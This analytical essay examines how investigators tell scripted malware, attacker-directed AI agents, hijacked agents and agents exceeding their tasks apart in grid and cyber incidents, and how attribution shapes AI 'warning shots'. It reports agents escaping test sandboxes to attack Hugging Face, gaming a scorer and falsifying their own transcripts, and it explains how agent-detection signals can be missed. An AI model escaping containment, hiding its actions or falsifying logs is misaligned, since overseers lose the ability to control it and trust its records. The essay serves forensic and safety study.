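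In June 2017 a safety controller shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later response, told a security conference in 2019 that the supplier had examined the equipment and diagnosed a mechanical fault. In August six controllers tripped, and responders found malware on an engineering workstation. The malware, now known as Triton, was designed to tamper with those controllers. Because of the wrong diagnosis, the intruders had about two more months in the plant's network.

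The opposite mistake happened at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois, in November 2011. After a pump failed, someone found a login from a Russian address in the logs from five months earlier, and a state intelligence center reported a foreign cyberattack. Federal investigators announced within two weeks that they had found no evidence of one. The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had been on holiday in Russia when the utility asked him for help. His username was in the log, so a phone call to him could have prevented the report.

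At Oldsmar, Florida, in February 2021, a water plant operator saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and changed it back at once. The county sheriff announced a remote intrusion three days later. In 2023 the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that an employee had probably caused the change by accident, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. These statements don't rule out a break-in, so the Oldsmar case is less certain than the other three. Evidence that the first investigators had not looked at settled those cases: radio traffic, files on a workstation, and a contractor who could explain his login.

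### Automatic action without AI

A program can attack a grid by itself without using AI. In December 2016, malware later named Industroyer opened breakers at a substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. The security company ESET reported in 2017 that the program could send commands in the standard protocols of grid equipment and had a built-in start time. No operator approved its commands, and nobody needed to be at a keyboard. But people had fixed its steps and targets in advance, so Industroyer is classed with relays rather than AI agents, because no learned model selected its actions.

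An AI agent can also write a program that behaves like ordinary malware. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. In its written reasoning, the model treated the registry as part of a simulation, but it was real, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour. An investigator examining one of those machines would have found a malicious program with fixed logic. Only Anthropic's transcripts showed that a model had written it and why.

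Investigators have to ask what ran on the damaged machine and, separately, what wrote or directed it, as with the factory relay whose setting an agent had changed.

### Four explanations for one log line

Suppose operator 7 denies making or approving the logged change from 600 to 300 MW in the invented blackout. Malware with fixed logic could have written the value. An intruder with the operator's password could have run an AI agent on the utility's network. Someone could have planted an instruction in a document that the utility's own agent read. Or the utility's agent could have entered the value unprompted, although its task was only to suggest changes.

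| Explanation | Records that would separate it from the others | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted malware | A copy of the program, whose fixed logic reproduces the commands | The utility, on its disks and in its network recordings |
| An AI agent directed by an attacker | The attacker's prompts and the agent's session transcripts | The attacker, and the model's vendor if the vendor hosts it |
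| A legitimate agent hijacked through its inputs | Everything the agent read, including its memory, and the origin of the planted text | The utility or its software supplier, and whoever stored the document |
| A legitimate agent that exceeded its task | Its full instructions, permissions and transcript, with no hostile text among its inputs | The utility, the supplier or the model's developer |

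Investigators can test recovered malware by running it on an isolated copy of the system. If it issues the commands recorded during the incident, the attack did not need a learned model to make choices while it ran. If the attack adapted to an obstacle that the malware has no instructions for, a person or a model was probably directing it. Failing to find malware proves little, because intruders often delete their tools.

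A victim will usually struggle to tell an attacker who uses an AI agent from one who doesn't. The best example involving operational technology (OT) comes from the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, where an unknown attacker entered the office network in January 2026. According to *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, the attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run most of the tools, including a 17,000-line script. Claude identified a server that linked the office network to industrial equipment and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the OT network.

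Dragos could describe Claude's part because another company, Gambit Security, had recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials. Dragos analyzed more than 350 items from it, most of them scripts that AI had written. These records also complicate the label "directed by an attacker". WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water industry's security group, notes that the attacker had not explicitly asked for OT systems. Claude seems to have singled out the industrial server on its own during a break-in that the attacker had initiated.

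More evidence of this kind comes from attackers who failed to protect their records. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server, as Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports. The prompts were often vague, but they show that a person chose to attack and left the details to the agents. The logs also revealed the attacker's identity and location, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). This evidence leaves out attackers who guard their servers better, so it probably makes AI-directed attacks look clumsier than they are.

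A hijacked agent works for its rightful owner and uses its own account, so neither the login nor the software looks wrong. Investigators need to know what the agent read before its behavior changed. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend logging every read and write of an agent's memory, because an attacker can plant text there that takes effect much later. They also recommend logging each task that one agent hands to another, to help find where the hostile instruction entered. The EU's logging rules do not prescribe fields for memory writes, tool calls or delegation, and an attacker who plants text a little at a time might go unnoticed until after the six-month minimum retention period has passed.

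Investigators can also replay the incident with a suspicious passage removed from the agent's inputs. If the agent stops proposing 300 MW, the passage made the difference. But replacing the frozen flow reading could have the same effect, and that reading might have frozen because of a broken sensor. To call the incident a hijacking, investigators need evidence that someone put the text or the false reading there on purpose. Hijacking is a poor default explanation because, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, there are still relatively few documented attacks on AI systems in operation, and attackers mostly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing.

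The hardest finding to support is that a legitimate agent exceeded its task unprompted, because the investigator must show that nobody told it to. That requires the agent's complete inputs, since one missing document could have contained the instruction. The task must also be clear. In tests, Anthropic told its models to break into a fictional target and said they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The company considers the resulting intrusions into real systems closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That is a fair description of the models' early steps, but in all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at some point that the system was real and did not stop the attack.

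### The Hugging Face intrusion

The fullest public record of an agent exceeding its task comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case shows how investigators on the two sides of an intrusion can each know a different part of what happened, although it was not an OT incident.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew the source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous AI agent system ran the attack from start to finish. The company had seen many thousands of actions coming from short-lived computing environments, with commands passing through public web services. It thought the attacker's software was built on a framework for security research. It reported the attack to law enforcement and said it did not know which model was responsible. It mentioned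 two possibilities, a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed and an unrestricted model that anyone can download.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit software weaknesses, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but the agents found a way out through the server that supplied their software packages. Hugging Face had been right that agents were involved, but neither of its guesses about the model was correct.

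| Point to establish | What Hugging Face knew on 16 July | What OpenAI's records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI was acting | Very probably, judging by its behavior | Yes, from the agents' transcripts |
| Which model | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and, mainly, an unreleased research model |
| Who was running it | Unknown | OpenAI, in an internal test |
| Whether anyone ordered the attack | Unknown, though the company treated it as a crime | Nobody did. The agents' task was to exploit other software. |

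OpenAI was slow to make the connection, although it held the transcripts. According to its technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems. That activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody yet saw a link.

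The link appeared on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face then reported that it had come across the same account in its investigation, along with the hostname of OpenAI's package server.

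These matches vary in strength. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where another attacker could also have found them, so a shared credential alone would have been weak evidence. OpenAI says the match made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The shared storage account was much harder to explain as coincidence. An internal hostname also points strongly to its owner, although an attacker could plant one as a decoy. Together, the matches made a convincing case, and each company needed the other to confirm what its own clues meant. This resembles the highest tier of evidence in HANSARD.

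OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its responders to agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and probe the network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took the server offline and closed the weaknesses they knew of, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. The agents found another way out within about two days. Staff could see much of what the agents were doing, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages.

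Hugging Face's evidence improved after July 16, partly through luck. While stopping the intrusion, it had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server they were using as a base. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's July 27 timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions by matching those logs with Hugging Face's own. Hugging Face had first tried to analyze the material with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to a downloadable model on its own computers. A utility might face the same obstacle in the first hours after an attack.

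Even with those logs, the timeline refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which investigators spent six days working at OpenAI's offices, found that roughly 700 agents had taken part. It also reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Nobody at Hugging Face could have counted the agents from the attack traffic.

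The explanation of the agents' purpose also changed. OpenAI's July announcement and Hugging Face's timeline both described an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR's investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks, and they had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers not obtained in the intended way. Investigators could see from the victim's logs which files the agents took, but could not reliably tell from them why the agents took those files.

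The developer's records had weaknesses too. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false entries. One technique made an agent appear to have run a different command than it had. METR describes all the falsification it saw as small in scale, so the main findings probably don't change. But investigators cannot assume that a tool log is safe from tampering by the agent it records. METR's team also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from its data.

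A third set of records turned up on public websites. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside researchers found web links that the agents had used to store pieces of code. One reassembled program scanned Hugging Face's internal network and another referred to OpenAI's package server, which tied the links to the intrusion. By 25 September the researchers had decoded more than 80,000 pieces. Hugging Face confirmed that they matched what it had found, but had not known about this list of links, which had stayed public for over two months. Third parties can therefore hold useful evidence without knowing it, and may delete it during routine cleanup.

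Hugging Face knew that something had happened, but in Anthropic's cases, the two affected organizations that the company reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic found the intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement, when it searched 141,006 test runs and identified six that had reached real systems. According to its follow-up assessment, Anthropic later found another incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. A developer therefore can't rule out its agents just because a search of its records finds nothing.

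### Tracing an agent to its owner

Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations partly because OpenAI happened to find the credentials. A protocol first proposed in May 2026, two months before the intrusion, would make such a connection deliberately. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, start from the fact that a victim can see what an agent does but not the account behind it. The company hosting the model can see the account and the text going in and out, but not what the agent does in the world. (They call linking the two "agent attribution", which is narrower than establishing what kind of thing caused an incident.)

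Their solution is to plant a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. The protocol has four steps:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorized body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places the canary where the agent should come across it, and notes the time. It could be an invented reference number in a customer-service message.
3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to the model's vendor.
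4. The vendor searches its logs for the canary and identifies the session and account in which it appears.

An exact phrase works if the agent's owner is not trying to hide. A criminal could remove the phrase by running software that rewrites all incoming text before the model sees it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of features that the agent needs for its work, such as the subject, layout and style of a web page, so an owner who strips them out also makes the agent worse at its job. The vendor then looks for sessions that contain enough of the planted features.

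How many are enough involves a trade-off, which an invented example can show. Suppose the authority plants eight features, and each appears by chance in one unrelated session out of ten. If the features are independent, an unrelated session has all eight with a probability of 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. Since the owner's software may remove a couple of them, the vendor might accept six:

P(at least 6 of 8) = 28 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9² + 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.000023

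Among a million sessions, that would produce about 23 false matches. If the time window is short enough to contain only 10,000 sessions, the expected number falls to about 0.23. But features such as subject and style tend to occur together, so false matches would be more common than calculated.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with exact phrases when the agent's owner is not trying to evade it, and say that the feature-based version withstood attempts to defeat it. But the protocol does not cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers, and it assumes an honest vendor that keeps logs. Someone must also plant the canary while the agent is still reading. The last action Hugging Face recovered dates from Monday 13 July, and the company says it detected the intrusion that week, so there may have been only hours to plant one. OpenAI would also have had to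 search both its internal tests and its customers' accounts.

A control system has few places to plant a canary, because much of what an agent reads there is numbers, and nobody should put a false line flow into a live grid to see who reacts. A harmless code in an equipment description or maintenance note would be safer, but would work only if the agent reads that text. A match would identify an account but would not show whether its owner ordered the action, someone hijacked the agent, or the agent exceeded its task. Investigators would still need the transcript and the instructions to determine that.

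### Recognizing an agent by its behavior

In 2024 Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI, tried to detect AI agents with a honeypot, a decoy server that invites attack. The researchers put instructions in the server's replies that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. They also timed each visitor's responses, since a person usually takes longer than about a second and a half to read a message and type an answer. A visitor that followed the instructions within that time was probably an agent.

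In about three months, the server recorded roughly 8.1 million attack attempts, of which eight looked like agents. When agents are this rare, even a very accurate test is hard to interpret, because one that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would have produced about eight flags with no agents present. The researchers rightly called their eight cases "potential" agents. The count is also a poor guide to 2026, because the models and how attackers use them have changed so much since.

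Both of Palisade's signals have become easier to miss. Developers now train models to ignore instructions hidden in what they read, and a model that ignores them will look more like a script. Timing is unreliable when an agent writes a program and lets it run. On Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's agents installed a small program that checked for new commands every five seconds. An investigator who measured only those checks would have seen the regular timing of conventional malware.

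In the newer Hugging Face intrusion, the 17,600 recovered actions were spread over about 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. That pace was not conclusive, because many scripts work far faster and a team of people working in shifts could probably match it. In a passage reposted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's engineers describe how the agents tried many paths that failed, switched channels when blocked, and returned repeatedly to earlier leads. This behavior is more telling than the pace, because a simple script would not adapt in this way and few people would have the patience to do it for days. The weaknesses the agents exploited were familiar ones that a capable human attacker could also have found.

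Hugging Face inferred from behavior that an AI was responsible, and the AI developer's records later confirmed it. Such confirmation is rare, and this is only one case. Nobody knows how often victims blame AI for the work of a skilled team with good scripts, because such a team has no reason to correct them.

Behavior would help even less in the hypothetical blackout. An agent that explores a network for days leaves thousands of actions to compare, but a change from 600 to 300 MW is only one number. The investigator would have to find out which program sent the change and what that program had read.

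## Why the line matters for warning shots

A finding that an AI agent caused a blackout could change how people outside the power industry think about AI. A warning shot is a limited incident that leads people to raise their estimate of a larger danger, or to act on it. *What happened*, a 2026 analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, calls a warning shot "clean" if AI is unambiguously at the center. The invented blackout would not be a clean warning shot, because a frozen reading and an overloaded operator were also part of it.

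The writer Gwern doubts that an incident can serve as a warning by itself, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible has happened yet, so people can disagree about whether the incident is a warning or a minor bug.

### Fire alarms and focusing events

Much of the debate about AI warning shots goes back to *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did not report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored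 the smoke.

Yudkowsky argues that people who see signs of a fire try to look calm while they check how others are reacting. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AI has no such alarm and that people should not wait for one. An official finding about an AI agent's part in a blackout might come close to one, since each regulator and utility would know that the others had read it.

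His colleague Nate Soares doubts that governments would respond well even to a clear alarm. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he notes that even after COVID-19 killed millions of people, governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that few people had a stake in that research, while enormous economic interests favor AI.

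Readers replied that governments had acted strongly after the September 11 attacks and had dealt with the Y2K computer bug before it did much harm. One suggested that AI companies might slow down after a warning shot even if no government made them. Another defended Soares by arguing that AI is a much harder problem than any of these. COVID-19 is only one case, so it cannot show that warning shots never work, but it does show that a warning shot can fail even when the harm is enormous.

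Political scientists have studied a similar question for decades. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls these focusing events, meaning sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over rules for cleaning up spills. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, which Birkland links to its intangible effects and an already polarized debate.

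An agent-caused blackout would share something with both, because everyone would notice the power cut but hardly anyone could see the agent's part in it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, also found that organized groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. Groups could easily do either by arguing over whether AI was responsible.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must also attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development because of it, and someone must have a workable policy ready. Vividness depends more on disrupted lives than on damaged equipment. The 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack never reached the pipeline's control systems, but Americans remember the lines for gasoline.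 The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours and made little lasting impression on people outside the security field.

### The argument for agreeing on a line

The argument that the line between automation and AI agents decides whether an incident works as a warning has four steps:

1. An incident changes people's views of AI risk only as far as they credit it to an AI agent.
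2. Incidents on grids and in plants always have familiar rival explanations.
3. The people who hold the records have an interest in which explanation prevails.
4. So, without a line agreed beforehand, the warning is lost or distorted.

Most of this is right for grids and plants, but the conclusion is too strong. People reacted to several AI incidents in 2026 even though nobody had agreed on a line.

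### How much attribution is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.20 probability that AI agents are dangerous in control rooms. If they are, the person expects an agent-caused incident in a given year with probability 0.5, and if they are not, with probability 0.1. The overall probability of such an incident is then:

0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.18

A blackout happens that year, and it is the only incident an agent might have caused. If an agent certainly caused it, the probability that agents are dangerous rises to 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. If an agent certainly did not, the year had no agent-caused incident, and the probability falls to 0.10 / 0.82, or 0.12.

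Investigators will often be unsure. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which averages the two results according to how confident one is. If q is the probability, after the investigation, that an agent caused the blackout, then:

new estimate = q × 0.56 + (1 − q) × 0.12

With q at 0.40, the new estimate is only about 0.30.

| Confidence that an agent caused the blackout | New estimate that agents are dangerous |
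|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.56 |

Attributing the incident to an agent with certainty multiplies the odds that agents are dangerous by 5, while the uncertain finding multiplies them by about 1.7. The uncertainty weakens the evidence just as seriously for a skeptic. Someone who started at 0.05 would move to 0.21 if the cause were certain, but only to about 0.08 on the uncertain finding that took the first person to 0.30.

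Uncertain findings can add up. If the cases were independent, three such years in a row would multiply the odds nearly fivefold, almost as much as one certain case would. But uncertain cases add up only if someone records them instead of filing each one under its most familiar cause.

The rule assumes that the only thing about the blackout that bears on the danger is whether an agent caused it. If investigators also learn that the utility let its agent change any setting without review, that is further evidence the rule does not cover. Few people revise their opinions by formula, so the calculation shows what a reasonable person would lose through poor attribution, not what the public would conclude.

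### Crediting AI too much

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* accepts that an incident can have the political effect of a warning shot even if AI did not cause it, provided people think it did. This is a good objection to the claim that accurate attribution matters. If news coverage makes people 90% confident that AI caused an incident when the evidence supports only 40%, their estimate rises to 0.51 instead of 0.30, and someone who wants stricter rules for AI may be tempted not to correct the mistake.

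A warning based on an incident wrongly blamed on AI is unlikely to last. Federal investigators dismissed the supposed Russian attack on the Illinois water district within two weeks, and a false story about a blackout caused by AI could be disproved as quickly. People would then have a reason to distrust the next report, which might be true. People who believe a false story also spend money on the wrong repair.

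People can overstate AI's role in an incident without intending to, because a rogue AI makes a better story than a frozen sensor. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends automated tools to flag incidents that the media over-represent, such as viral cases with little harm. Such a tool would correct the count of incidents, but it could not establish what caused any particular one.

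### Familiar explanations

In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. When *Warning shots for AI existential risk* appeared, nobody had confirmed whether AI had contributed. People could reasonably treat the attack as the ordinary crime that utilities have suffered for years, and it is hard to say how much it should change anyone's view of AI.

"Always" is an exaggeration in this argument, since good records can settle the cause. OpenAI's transcripts showed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, leaving no serious rival explanation. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* is also fairly optimistic about recognizing AI in cyberattacks, because the speed of an attack can show that AI was involved. But the essay considers it practically certain that the next attack on critical infrastructure will use some AI. If that is right, investigators will soon learn very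 little from finding AI in an attack and will have to ask how much difference it made.

Familiar explanations are also hard to dismiss because they are often true. A report on the invented blackout could accurately blame the frozen reading and the overloaded operator without mentioning the agent.

Even complete records may not settle the argument. The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that OpenAI's software broke into Hugging Face but sees no rogue agent. In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, he argues that systems in the ExploitGym test are built to get around restrictions and hack servers, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. This explains why the agents had the skills but is less convincing about the target. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company, and *What happened* notes that OpenAI's staff had taken steps to stop them from getting out.

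### Who benefits from which explanation

Companies involved in an incident may have reasons to leave AI out of their accounts of it. A utility may want to protect an expensive AI contract, and a vendor may want to blame the utility's sensor. In the Amazon dispute, the company that held the records insisted that the cause was "user error".

Other parties have reasons to say an AI agent played a part in an incident. A utility with poor maintenance might prefer to blame its vendor's agent, and an AI developer might rather blame a frighteningly capable model than careless staff. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the researcher Johannes Klingebiel, who thought OpenAI and Hugging Face seemed to suggest that the model was to blame. A commentary in Lawfare argues that OpenAI's account of the break-in also served as a product demonstration, though it does not accuse the company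 of staging anything. The commentary uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for warnings that double as advertising.

If the incentives to exaggerate AI's part and to hide it were equally strong, they would add noise to the record without systematically hiding AI's part. *What happened* gives three reasons to think hype did not distort the July case much. Hugging Face, the victim, published the main facts before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating a crime the police already knew about. And a model that attacks a company unprompted is harder to sell than one a criminal has misused. *We have been warned* argues that OpenAI had no attractive alternative to disclosure, since a cover-up would have looked far worse once it came out.

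That pressure would be much weaker after a blackout. Hugging Face had its own logs and could publish them, but a household that loses power has no records from the control room. The interests of the utility and its vendor therefore matter more, because if both prefer to talk about a faulty sensor, nobody outside may be able to contradict them.

A public statement about an incident does not necessarily help, because it may leave people to guess the cause. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studied 48 incidents, all from a public AI incident database, to which a company or other responsible party had officially responded. It counted any statement that acknowledged the incident as a response, even if the statement did not explain the cause.

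### A mistake, or something nobody asked for

"Agents are dangerous" can mean at least two things. It can mean that agents make damaging mistakes while doing what people asked, or that they pursue things nobody asked for and get around controls to do so. An incident can be strong evidence for one of these claims and almost no evidence for the other.

| What happened | Estimate it should raise | Estimate it should hardly change |
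|---|---|---|
| An agent trusts a frozen reading and proposes a bad setting | That agents make costly mistakes in control rooms | That agents evade controls to pursue their own course |
| An agent breaks out of a test and into another company | That agents evade controls, and that developers struggle to contain them | That agents misjudge sensor readings |
| A criminal directs an agent against a water utility | That AI makes attackers more capable | That agents act without being told to |

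Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.20 to the claim that agents evade controls. If agents that evade controls are just as likely as well-behaved ones to trust a frozen reading, the hypothetical blackout leaves that estimate at 0.20, even if the agent certainly caused it. The same blackout could raise the estimated probability that agents make damaging mistakes to 0.56. A headline about a "rogue AI blackout" would lead readers to raise the first estimate instead of the second.

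Some incidents are harder to classify. At Monterrey, Claude seems to have picked out the industrial server unprompted, but it did so during a criminal's intrusion. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database without being asked, but its aim appears to have been ordinary. Each incident should raise both estimates somewhat. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets a stricter standard of behavior that only misalignment explains, such as a model clearly subverting security measures to escape.

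*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence, expects any clear AI disaster to come from a much weaker system than the ones they fear most. In their view, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would leave no one a chance to learn from an accident. Their argument is a good reason not to infer much about superintelligence from a bad relay setting. It is less persuasive when an agent evades controls, because developers may train stronger systems with similar methods, and the same tendency could carry over.

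### Whether the label changes the repair

An engineer might object that the label makes no difference. Whether the 300 MW came from an agent, a table or an engineer, the utility should do the same things after the hypothetical blackout. It should reject old readings, send operators fewer suggestions and test each new armed amount against the live flow.

This is mostly right for that utility, but less so for regulators and other utilities, which have to decide how much to let agents do. In the earlier replays, the old table did almost as badly as the agent, so the main lesson for other utilities is about frozen readings. If the table had rarely failed, they would have reason to reconsider giving an agent the same job. Attribution can therefore weaken a warning about AI as well as strengthen it, and an accurate finding is useful in both cases.

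The label can also change the repair. If the agent would have proposed 300 MW even with a correct reading, a new sensor would not prevent the next blackout.

It also helps to agree on the line before an incident, because people find it hard to agree on definitions once they know whom the answer will embarrass. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* claims that several earlier warning shots failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. Its author found ChatGPT's arrival alarming only because of years spent working out what such an event would mean. *Preparing for a warning shot* also argues for planning ahead, especially for ambiguous incidents.

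*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers decide in advance which events count as incidents, then report them promptly to a government agency. This lets providers write the definition even though they have a stake in it. The proposal would reduce this problem by giving the agency extensive access to the affected system, and it suggests letting customers and other developers report incidents too.

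*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested a set of criteria on ten incidents. One was a near miss in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In another, AI might have detected the harm but had no part in causing it. It is better to find the gaps in a definition by testing it on cases like these than to discover them after a blackout.

On the North American grid, the "AI agent involved" attribute would be a simple start, but it may end up on most reports, which would make it a poor fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. A finding that an agent contributed, with the baseline stated, would come closer.

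Even a perfect finding about an AI agent's part in an incident might not make anyone more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AI development as a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A warning shot may persuade the competitors that a disaster would be worse than they thought, but the disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally. The added harm therefore doesn't change the advantage of leading over following, and the pressure to race stays the same.

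The warning can even speed up the race if each competitor thinks it is the safer one. Suppose, for illustration, that a company puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival does. If a warning shot doubles the estimated harm from a disaster from 100 to 200, the expected harm grows by 10 if the company wins and by 20 if it loses. The company now has more reason to hurry, and so does a rival that makes the same calculation about itself. In the model, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to bring in rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for harm to others. This result applies more to AI developers than to utilities that buy agents, because the utilities are not in this kind of race.

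### Reactions to the incidents of 2026

Before July 2026, several incidents with a fairly clear AI role had produced little response. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, begins its list with a hacking campaign in which a Chinese state group used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work. Anthropic reported this in November 2025, and Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the following winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The related intrusion at Monterrey's water utility also got little attention outside the security industry.

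The reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion was much stronger. The day after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) discussed whether regulation would follow. Anthropic then found intrusions by its own models. On 3 August leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve all relevant data.

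Within days, on 5 August, OpenAI and Britain's AI safety institute disclosed further cases, including an agent that faked identities to plant malware (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Meta reported a case of its own the next day. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* had complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications. By late August, after two detailed investigations, The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* described a growing number of influential people who called the breach a long-feared warning shot.

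OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an October poll by AP-NORC, found that 64% of US adults held that view.

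How much of this the July intrusion caused differs from case to case:

- **The letters from Congress and the states.** Both were about the intrusion, so the causal link is about as clear as such links get.
- **The September pause.** OpenAI stopped after another research model gained limited internet access. The immediate trigger was therefore a new incident, although July may have made the company quicker to act.
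- **The planned EU investigations.** Both companies had disclosed that their agents broke out of tests and into other systems, and the Commission had reportedly asked them by mid-October how they contain and test their models. The disclosures probably mattered a great deal. But the investigations had not opened by early December, and the Commission had gained new powers over such models on 2 August, so the timing is partly a coincidence.
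- **Public concern.** A single poll shows a level, not a change. Respondents had also heard other alarming news, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call on 3 September to pause AI development.

It is also hard to say why the July incidents got a reaction when the earlier ones did not. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that presentation probably made much of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that their incidents mattered, whereas the details of the Mexican case came from lesser-known security companies. But OpenAI's agents had also used a previously unknown software flaw, and nobody had directed them at their victim. With several differences at once, a single comparison cannot show which ones mattered.

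The year's events support the claim that people must attribute an incident to AI before it changes their views of AI. They also show that attribution is not enough, since people knew about AI's part in the Mexican case and mostly ignored it. The events count against the claim that a warning needs a line agreed beforehand, because there was no agreed line in July and the developers' admissions made one unnecessary. But a utility that never learns what its agent did cannot admit it, so such admissions cannot be relied on after a grid incident.

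AI developers have noticed that they lack their own rules for disclosing incidents. In early September, outside researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI responded that it was past time to set standards for when and how it shares such incidents, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026).

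### The attacks on Germany's grid

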